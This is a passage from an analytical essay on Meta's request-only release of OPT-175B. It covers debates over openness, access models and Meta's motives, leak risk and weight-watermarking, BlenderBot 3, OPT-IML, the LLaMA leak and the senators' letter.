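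Giansiracusa also doubted that restricting the weights would make propaganda much more expensive. OpenAI charged between 0.1 and 7 cents for about 1,000 words, depending on the version of GPT-3, and he based his argument on the lowest price. Someone who wanted text as good as OPT-175B's would presumably have needed the most expensive version, which cost $70 for a million words instead of $1. That is still very little, and paying it would be much easier than finding five A100 GPUs to run OPT-175B.

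OpenAI could close an abusive customer's account. Giansiracusa replied that this turns the problem into content moderation, which is notoriously hard. Even so, a company that catches some abusers has more control over its model than one that has already handed over the weights.

### The dispute over the word "open"

Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, called the release a good step for open science and expected OPT-175B to help with some of his group's research. But he told IEEE Spectrum that a model available only on request, under a noncommercial licence, "falls short of truly open". His group had already released GPT-NeoX-20B without these restrictions, though that model was much smaller.

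Programmers who discussed the announcement online were blunter. Some wanted to download the model and try to run it, and did not see why they should have to ask, especially as they had no academic post and doubted Meta would accept them. One complained that people had spent years building up open source and open research, and that a company with enormous revenues was now weakening the meaning of "open". He suggested "available" instead, and added that noncommercial clauses are legally complicated in universities, presumably because so much university research has company funding or leads to a start-up.

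Complaints like these treat the request form and the licence as one restriction, though they had different effects. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has since published a definition for AI. According to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), the definition requires open-source licences for the weights, the code, and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it. Every OPT model fails to meet it because of its noncommercial licence, so dropping the request form would have made OPT-175B much easier to get but would not have brought it closer to being open source.

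Critics use the term "open-washing" for marketing a restricted model as open, but *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) finds no clear consensus on what openness means in AI, which makes cases of it hard to identify. Meta AI stated both restrictions in its announcement, which counts against any claim that it misled people, but some of the press overlooked them. The Decoder called OPT an open-source model in its headline, and Slator's *Meta Open Sources Its Latest Large Language Model* mentioned an "open-source license" that did not exist. MIT Technology Review wrote that the model would go to any researcher who wanted to study it. Meta did not write these descriptions, but they were predictable because it had put "Open" in the model's name and "Democratizing" in the announcement's title.

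Meta responded to Leahy that research should come before deployment. Joelle Pineau told IEEE Spectrum that there was "so much more to be done" to examine the model's harms, and that researchers in the wider community should do it rather than closed laboratories. Singh disagreed in part. He wanted commercial access to at least the smaller models, because it can help people understand a model's practical limitations. He has a point, since benchmarks don't measure how customers behave when a chatbot confidently gives them a wrong answer, but commercial access would mean testing the models on those customers.

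People who run models on their own computers seem to care less about definitions. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, found that users routinely accept that they could never retrain a large model, so they see little practical value in having the full training pipeline. They judge a release by what they can do with it. By that standard, OPT-66B was useful to those with the hardware to run it, but OPT-175B was nearly useless to hobbyists, who were not eligible for access. Scientists who need to know what a model was trained on have more reason to insist on the strict definition.

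Other critics thought that no change to the terms would have made the release democratic. Dickson, in *Don't expect large language models like the next GPT to be democratized*, welcomed Meta's transparency but argued that large models inherently favour big technology companies. Because the models cost so much, more laboratories will have to take those companies' money, giving the companies more say over what everyone studies. This goes further than Maarten Sap's remark that few laboratories could run OPT-175B. A university with plenty of GPUs would still be studying a model whose size, language and training text Meta had chosen. The code and the logbook made it somewhat easier to build an alternative, but a laboratory would still have had to fund it.

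### The case for keeping the weights on a server

Clark thought it "a big deal" that approved researchers would get the weights, but warned that this made the model more likely to spread beyond them. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that the model could produce harmful content both by itself and through the applications researchers built on it, Slator reported.

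Pineau acknowledged "a non-zero risk" of harm, as well as a risk to Meta's reputation, and said she had discussed how best to release the model countless times. She rejected the idea of withholding a model because it might be dangerous, calling that "not a research mindset". This does not really answer the people who favoured an API, because they wanted researchers to have access in a form that Meta could revoke.

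Two weeks after the announcement, four researchers at Stanford University described a way to combine the control that an API offers with the deeper research that weights allow. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a developer can put the weights on machines it controls and let researchers work on them there.

Giving researchers remote access to a hosted model would probably have been the best alternative to sending out copies of OPT-175B. Researchers could have read the activations and retrained the model without needing their own GPUs, and Meta could have shut out anyone who abused it. At five A100s per copy, a separate copy for each of the 668 entities that Meta had approved by July would have taken 3,340 A100s, more than three times as many as Meta used for training. But the entities would not all have used the model at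 once, and twenty shared copies would have needed only 100 A100s, plus more for anyone who wanted to retrain the model.

The drawback is that researchers would have depended on Meta. It could have watched their experiments, which rival laboratories would have disliked, and it could have switched the model off, as OpenAI later did with the original GPT-3. Whether control over the model would justify these drawbacks depends on how much damage the model could do, and neither Meta nor its critics had published an estimate of that.

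### Who should have decided

Liang and colleagues at Stanford were less concerned with which option a developer chose than with the developer choosing alone. They argued that one company's unsafe release can harm many people who had no say in it, and that companies working separately waste effort because each has to discover the same harms for itself. They also objected to using "democratisation" to mean giving more people access, because they saw democracy as a way of governing collectively through fair procedures. In that sense, the release of OPT-175B was not democratic, since Meta chose the terms and the recipients. They proposed a board of developers and outsiders that would review researchers' requests and advise the developer, who would make the final decision.

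The post listed Meta alongside EleutherAI and BigScience as favouring broadly open release, and was not meant as an attack on the company. Percy Liang had called OPT-175B an exciting step on Twitter, and the post thanks Susan Zhang, first author on the OPT paper, for her feedback.

One of their recommendations would have changed the release considerably. They wanted developers to widen access in stages, each tied to conditions such as enough time for analysis and a safety standard the model must meet. Meta also planned to expand access gradually but published no conditions, so outsiders could not tell what would lead Meta to widen access or to stop expanding it.

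The main objection to collective review is that it takes time. Meta received more than 4,500 requests in twelve weeks, and a panel of busy academics would have struggled to read them. It is also unclear who would have had the standing to appoint one in 2022.

The Partnership on AI came closest to giving outside approval. In *Recommendations in Practice*, it presented OPT-175B as an example of researchers following its guidance and singled out Meta's disclosure of how much computing power it had used. Meta belongs to the Partnership, so this approval was not independent.

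In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face noted that a developer that restricts access keeps making the critical decisions, which further concentrates power. Leahy's solution was to let everyone have the model. That would have ended Meta's power over applicants, but Meta would still have decided alone whether to publish, which was the Stanford group's concern.

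### Meta's interests

Several commentators suspected that the release served Meta's business interests. TNW's *Meta’s free GPT-3 replica exposes the business benefits of AI transparency* (2022) pointed out that outside experts would look for flaws and fixes without being on Meta's payroll, and that the publicity might soften criticism of the company's secrecy. *GPT-Free* added that Meta could win goodwill while it was being criticized for spreading hatred and misinformation, recruit engineers already familiar with its code, and embarrass OpenAI. A programmer in one online discussion guessed that the request form was a way to build a list for Meta's recruiters. WHYY's *As AI language skills grow, so do scientists’ concerns*, an article on BLOOM, described Meta as calling for openness while it tried to catch up with Google and OpenAI.

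Nearly all of this is inferred from what would have benefited the company. The best direct evidence from the time comes from IEEE Spectrum, where Pineau acknowledged a lot of interest inside Meta in using OPT-175B commercially. The licence made commercial use more valuable to Meta because it barred everyone else from it, while Meta owned the model and could apply to it whatever improvements outsiders published. That does not mean the researchers who arranged the release did it for the product teams.

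Meta was more candid a year later. "We're not a charity," Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, said in an interview carried by WFAE (2023). He expected outsiders to produce innovations that Meta could build into its own products. GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* argued that openness also helps Meta hire from universities, where researchers expect to publish. But Clegg was talking about Llama 2, and GZERO Media about Meta's strategy after ChatGPT had changed the market, so neither is good evidence of what Meta wanted in May 2022.

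Pineau told MIT Technology Review that the release was "a no-brainer" because many of her colleagues had been university researchers and knew how far universities had fallen behind industry. At a 2023 workshop, she reviewed several of Meta's releases, including OPT-175B, and argued that opening a technology to a larger and more diverse community speeds up progress, according to Stanford HAI's *How to Promote Responsible Open Foundation Models* (2023). That reason is both scientific and commercial.

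Singh told IEEE Spectrum that the restrictions probably had "less to do with potential damage than claimed". He suggested that a ban on commercial use, or a paywall, might be the only way for a company to justify building and releasing such a model. If he was right, Leahy was comparing OPT-175B with an open release that Meta's management would never have approved, and the real alternative was no release. The obstacle was not permanent, since Meta allowed most businesses to use Llama 2 only fourteen months later, but by then it had much stronger commercial reasons to allow commercial use.

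Meta's motives do not settle whether the design was sound. Researchers who received the weights could run the same experiments whether Meta had acted out of principle or for publicity, and sincere people can still write a bad screening rule. Motives do affect how long an arrangement lasts. A company that shares its models because it suits its strategy may stop when the strategy changes, which is one reason Liang and colleagues did not want release to depend on a single developer's commitments.

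### Where later scholars placed the release

Later writers have classified OPT-175B more often than they have assessed it, and its classification depends on what they measure. Solaiman's gradient has six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and she places OPT-175B among the downloadable systems, one level below fully open. Downloadable systems are not fully open mainly because the developer withholds components such as the training data. She treats gating as a condition that a developer can add at several levels. She considers it unreliable for downloads, because researchers share things within their circles and the developer cannot monitor them, but still a barrier.

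*BloombergGPT* looks instead at how people get the weights. It places the OPT method between BLOOM's open download and GPT-3's API.

More recent work has mostly stopped rating openness on a single scale. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a debate that increasingly concerns which parts of a system a developer discloses, to whom and on what conditions. This approach suits OPT because Meta released the whole logbook but none of the assembled training text.

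*Beyond Release* (2025) supports one of the complaints from 2022, that developers who pick researchers by area of expertise may miss contributions they did not foresee. Meta accepted a wide range of topics, but its preference for applicants with related publications carried much the same risk. The paper also calls for more work on which research is most urgent and how much access it requires. Meta offered every approved applicant the full weights, although some projects, such as translation, could probably have started with an API.

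The terms still look generous for researchers who were given access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) considers outside testers' access to the model, the information they receive about it and the time they have. Recipients of OPT-175B had the whole model, an unusually detailed record of its training and no deadline. By contrast, the OpenAI and Anthropic researcher programmes listed in *After the Award* (2026) let researchers use models on the companies' own servers.

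*Beyond the Binary* (2026) comes closest to endorsing Meta's method. It recommends that developers keep most models open, but suggests limiting downloads of the most advanced ones to credentialed researchers when a model exceeds a defined safety threshold and offers clear scientific benefit. Meta checked credentials but did not set such a threshold. Under this rule, it would have had to show that OPT-175B exceeded the threshold and OPT-66B did not, or else publish both. The paper also expresses little confidence in licences, citing the alleged military use of Meta's open models, which their terms prohibited.

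### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement was about facts that nobody knew in May 2022, and most of them are still unknown. Leahy and the programmers thought the request form would keep out many people who could have used the model well, while the more enthusiastic journalists assumed it would keep out hardly any researchers. Meta never published how many requests it refused, and that number would not have included people who read the conditions and did not apply.

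Establishing what misuse the restriction prevented is even harder. It would require finding a person who wanted OPT-175B for a harmful purpose, failed to get it and had no good substitute. GPT-3 was a substitute from the start, and so was BLOOM from July 2022. After that, the request form could only have stopped misuse for which BLOOM was unsuitable. A lack of reported abuse would not prove that the screening worked, because the hardware requirements may have deterred more abusers than the form did.

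Some of the research done with OPT-175B has been published, though researchers could have done much of it with smaller models or BLOOM. Nobody can know what rejected applicants would have discovered with the weights. The licence did not require recipients to report back to Meta, so a laboratory that spent a month getting the model to run and learned nothing from it would probably have left no public record.

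## Whether Meta kept control of the weights, and what it did with later models

By late July 2022 Meta had approved 668 entities to receive OPT-175B. Once they had downloaded the weights, keeping them from everyone else depended on the recipients' conduct and computer security. Meta could end a recipient's licence by sending a notice, but this would not delete any copies the recipient had.

With so many recipients, even a careful group is likely to lose a copy eventually. Suppose each entity had a 0.1% chance per year of letting its copy out, by sharing it or through a break-in, and that these chances were independent. The chance of at least one escape in a year would be:

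1 − 0.999⁶⁶⁸ ≈ 49%

If each entity had a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 96%. These rates are made up, since nobody has measured the real ones, and some approved entities may never have downloaded the weights. Even so, Meta would have needed extremely reliable recipients to keep the overall risk low, and none of its three priority criteria concerned security.

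### Predictions of a leak and the idea of marking copies

In a May 2022 discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one user called a leak inevitable and expected criminals and scammers, not the general public, to end up with the weights. Another suggested that people with bad intentions could pay a graduate student for a copy.

Other users thought Meta could trace a leak by marking each copy. In the simplest version, Meta would add 0.01 to a different randomly chosen weight in each recipient's copy. The change would barely affect the model's output, and Meta could find the source of a leaked copy by looking for the altered weight. But a leaker could hide the mark by making small random changes to the whole model or training it a little further. Two recipients could also find the marks immediately by comparing their files.

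One user replied with a sturdier scheme. Meta would use a fixed rule to select 2 million weights and alter half of them, in a different pattern for each recipient. An innocent recipient's pattern would match a leaked copy at about 1 million of those positions by chance, typically give or take 700. The leaker's pattern would match at nearly all 2 million. Even if random changes had scrambled 90% of those positions, the leaker's pattern would still match at about 1.1 million, far more than chance could explain.

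This scheme also makes it harder to remove the marks by comparing copies. Two recipients can see only the positions where their patterns differ, about 1 million. If they reset those at random, the altered copy still matches each of their patterns at about 1.5 million positions. Ten recipients could do much better, because their patterns all agree at only about 3,900 positions. The altered copy would then match each of their patterns at about 1,950 more positions than expected by chance, and among 668 recipients an innocent one could easily match as many. The objectors were right that marks can be removed, but with a good scheme it might take ten copies rather than two.

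A mark also identifies only whose copy leaked. One user pointed out that the recipient's computer might have been compromised, and said it seemed harsh to punish researchers for not being security experts. Marking would therefore do more to deter deliberate sharing than to prevent theft. It is unknown whether Meta marked the copies of OPT-175B.

### Evidence that OPT-175B circulated

There is no known reliable report that the OPT-175B weights leaked, though recipients could have passed copies on privately. When LLaMA leaked in March 2023, a Vice report excerpted in Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Vice's journalists had evidently not heard of any earlier leak of OPT-175B.

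However, Neko-Institute-of-Science later posted what appears to be a copy of OPT-175B publicly on Hugging Face, probably in 2023. The upload, *OPT-175B-NumPy*, included a folder of weights and a licence file. According to Hugging Face's *OPT 175B NumPy*, the uploader converted the model on their own hardware, using about 600 gigabytes of hard disk space in place of main memory, and recommended FlexGen for running it. They did not explain where they got the original files.

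Some indirect evidence suggests that the copy is complete. The repository includes a 48.8-kilobyte settings file of a kind that can list large files one by one, and it is big enough for several hundred entries. A full copy in this format would need about that many, because each of the model's 96 layers contains six large tables of numbers. The file's size does not prove that the tables hold the real weights, but someone could check by running the model and comparing its test scores with Meta's.

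It is also unclear whether the upload was unauthorised. The uploader may have been an approved recipient, and the licence allowed some redistribution. But if the copy is genuine, anyone could get the weights without filling in Meta's form, which defeated the purpose of screening. The repository was still online more than a year after the uploads, with only six "likes", so Meta had either not noticed it, not objected to it or failed to get it removed.

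### BlenderBot 3 and its public demonstration

Meta soon released another model in the same way as OPT. On 5 August 2022 it announced BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that could search the internet and remember earlier conversations. Anyone could download the versions with 3 and 30 billion parameters. The largest version, built from OPT-175B, was available only on request, to the same groups that could apply for OPT-175B. It needed 384 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with 56 for the 30-billion-parameter version, according to ParlAI's *BlenderBot 3*, a page on the site of Meta's dialogue research project.

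Meta also put the largest version on a public website, where any adult in the United States could talk to it. Three months earlier, Zhang and colleagues had called the technology premature for commercial deployment.

Meyer (2022) reported in the Fortune article *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* that the chatbot began producing antisemitic tropes and denying that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election almost as soon as the site opened. He largely accepted Meta's case for a public trial, but thought limiting it to the United States could build an American bias into later products.

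Joelle Pineau defended the demonstration in a note that Meta added to its announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022). She argued that public trials were important for closing the gap between research systems and products. The original announcement had similarly argued that researchers cannot predict or simulate every conversation in a laboratory. Users had to confirm they understood that the chatbot was for research and entertainment and might make offensive statements, and they had to promise not to provoke such statements.

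The chatbot demonstration does not directly contradict the OPT paper, because it was free and experimental. Meta had also trained the model further on conversations, as Zhang and colleagues had recommended for anyone wanting to use OPT-175B in dialogue. But the OPT model card ruled out "real-world deployments", and *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the chatbot's technical report, describes it in the subtitle as "a deployed conversational agent". Meta was not bound by its own licence, because it owned the model. Meta could still filter the chatbot's answers or close the site.

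By 8 August Meta had collected 70,000 conversations. About a quarter of participants had given feedback on a total of 260,000 of the chatbot's messages, marking 0.11% of them, or about 290, as inappropriate. The true rate may well have been higher, since people who deliberately provoked an offensive answer had little reason to report it.

Meta's researchers trained an updated model, BlenderBot 3x, on conversations and feedback from people who had agreed to share their chats. ParlAI's *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* reports that people preferred BlenderBot 3x to BlenderBot 3 and that it gave safer answers in difficult conversations.

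### OPT-IML and the size cutoff

In December 2022 Meta announced a version of OPT that followed instructions better. In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) describe further training the 30- and 175-billion-parameter models on about 2,000 language tasks phrased as instructions, using 128 A100 GPUs for the larger model. As with the original OPT release, Meta let anyone download the 30-billion version and planned to offer the larger one on request "soon", according to The Decoder's *OPT-IML*. It is unclear whether any applicant ever received the larger model.

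The results make it harder to justify restricting models by size alone. The table shows how models that Iyer and colleagues trained on the full set of tasks scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Access to weights | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | Open download | 24.2% | 26.1% |
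| OPT-175B | On request | 27.3% | 34.2% |
| OPT-IML-Max 30B | Open download | 46.3% | 43.2% |
| OPT-IML-Max 175B | Planned on request | 49.1% | 47.1% |

A model that anyone could download now did much better on this test than the one Meta had restricted in May. Iyer and colleagues also found that, on another set of tasks, the tuned 30-billion-parameter model beat the original OPT-175B by 20% without worked examples and by 12% with five.

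These tests measure question answering, and the original OPT-175B may still have been better at writing long, convincing text, which would matter more to someone producing propaganda. But if Meta restricted access at 175 billion parameters because it expected larger models to be more capable, and therefore more dangerous, it should have reconsidered that threshold once further training could make a smaller model more capable at many tasks. Iyer and colleagues warned that the new models still carried the usual risks of false statements, toxic language and stereotypes, but did not explain why only the larger one required approval.

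### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and approved researchers case by case, this time for every size of the model. Within about a week, someone had posted a torrent, a file that lets people download data from one another, on the anonymous forum 4chan. The torrent was working by 4 March, according to comments on a download script on GitHub (2023).

The person who made the torrent had accidentally included the personal download link that Meta had sent them. Meta could therefore probably identify whose approval the leaker had used, even without hidden marks in the weights, but not whether that person had posted the files. The script on GitHub used the same link and fetched the model about 3.6 times faster than the torrent, so the link evidently worked for anyone who had it. Approved recipients of OPT-175B had also received a download link, but it is unknown whether other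 people could have used it.

LLaMA's approval process closely resembled OPT-175B's, with the same kinds of applicants and nearly the same licence. Yet LLaMA was on public file-sharing networks within days, while there is no known report of OPT-175B spreading this way. The models' sizes may be one reason. The table shows how much memory the weights need at 16 bits per parameter and after compression to 4 bits.

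| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 26 GB | 6.5 GB |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 130 GB | 32.5 GB |
| OPT-175B | 350 GB | 87.5 GB |

The smallest LLaMA model, once compressed, could fit on an ordinary laptop, and Slashdot noted that 4chan users were soon claiming to run LLaMA on their own machines. OPT-175B was much less useful to hobbyists because, even with FlexGen, it was too slow for conversation on a machine with one cheap GPU. Its size may therefore have protected it more than screening did.

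LLaMA also performed better for its size. Meta reported that even the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests, so it offered better results on far cheaper hardware. Public interest in language models had grown enormously since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. And BLOOM was a free substitute for OPT-175B, but there was no free substitute of similar quality for LLaMA.

The apparent copy of OPT-175B on Hugging Face attracted little attention even though nobody needed approval to download it, which fits either explanation. But LLaMA had made OPT largely obsolete by then, so the lack of interest is weak evidence of how many people would have wanted a public copy in the summer of 2022. Meta may also have screened LLaMA applicants less carefully. Two releases are too few to separate these causes, but they show that a request form and a licence were not enough to contain a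 model that many people wanted and could run.

### The senators' questions and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the two leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They thought Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread widely, given the "seemingly minimal protections" in its release. They acknowledged that researchers with the full model could do work that was harder with closed systems, but argued that a company could respond to abuse more effectively if it kept the model on its own servers.

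Their evidence of the danger was mixed. LLaMA would write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused. But the actual uses they cited were a Stanford chatbot, Alpaca, which its makers took down partly because it gave false information, and people automating conversations on the dating app Tinder. Neither example shows that the leak had led to serious crime, though the leak was only three months old.

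Several of the senators' questions would have applied equally well to OPT-175B. They asked Meta:

- how many researchers it had approved, and by what criteria;
- what safeguards it had used to keep the weights from spreading;
- whether it had considered an API, or letting researchers run the model in a restricted environment that Meta controlled;
- whether it had a policy for withholding models based on their abilities or number of parameters.

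An answer to the last question could have explained why Meta released OPT-66B openly but restricted OPT-175B. The senators wanted replies by 15 June, but no written reply from Meta is publicly known. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach to AI", according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

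Six weeks after the letter, on 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 and allowed most businesses to use it commercially. Meta was no longer trying to limit its main language models to researchers. A Hacker News user had predicted in May 2022 that Meta would eventually release OPT in full, perhaps under looser terms, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Meta never announced an open download of OPT-175B, but its release of Llama 2 was closer to that prediction.

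The leak may have influenced this decision, since it had shown that approving individual researchers did little to contain a popular model. But Meta could still have kept Llama 2 on its servers, as the senators had suggested. The commercial reasons Nick Clegg gave at the time are enough to explain why it released the weights instead.

### Approval requests on Hugging Face

Meta kept using request forms after it opened its models to businesses. On Hugging Face, the discussion page for one Llama model has pinned answers about access requests and a thread called "Why rejected?" A user quoted a notice that another model's authors had rejected the request. Meta had relaxed its rules on use but could still turn down individual applicants.

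Meta also requires approval for SAM 3.1, a model that outlines and tracks objects in images and video. Two rejected applicants appealed publicly in 2026. One, landrock0720, wrote in *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access* that they were an independent researcher who wanted to label pictures of industrial materials. The other, bugs-creator, wrote in *Request to reset and reconsider rejected SAM 3.1 access* that they wanted to track robots and the objects they handled in research videos. Both promised not to pass on the weights and not to use the model for surveillance, biometric identification or military purposes, three uses that the OPT licence had also banned.

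Both asked Meta to set their requests back to "pending", which suggests that they could not apply again. landrock0720 offered to correct any incomplete or inconsistent information, so they probably did not know why Meta had refused them. Neither thread shows a reply from Meta. Two complaints are too few to show how many applicants Meta refuses, and both accounts are one-sided. But these applicants knew that Meta had made a decision, unlike the applicant from Nanjing who waited for news about OPT-175B in 2023. An independent researcher could not have applied for OPT-175B under the terms of Meta's invitation.

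Anthropic's programme for outside researchers, one of those listed in *After the Award*, avoids much of the problem Meta had with OPT. Anthropic also decides whom to admit, but those it admits use its models on the company's servers, so it can withdraw access from someone it should not have admitted. Meta had to judge applicants correctly before it sent the download link, though its approach gave recipients of OPT-175B the whole model to study and keep.
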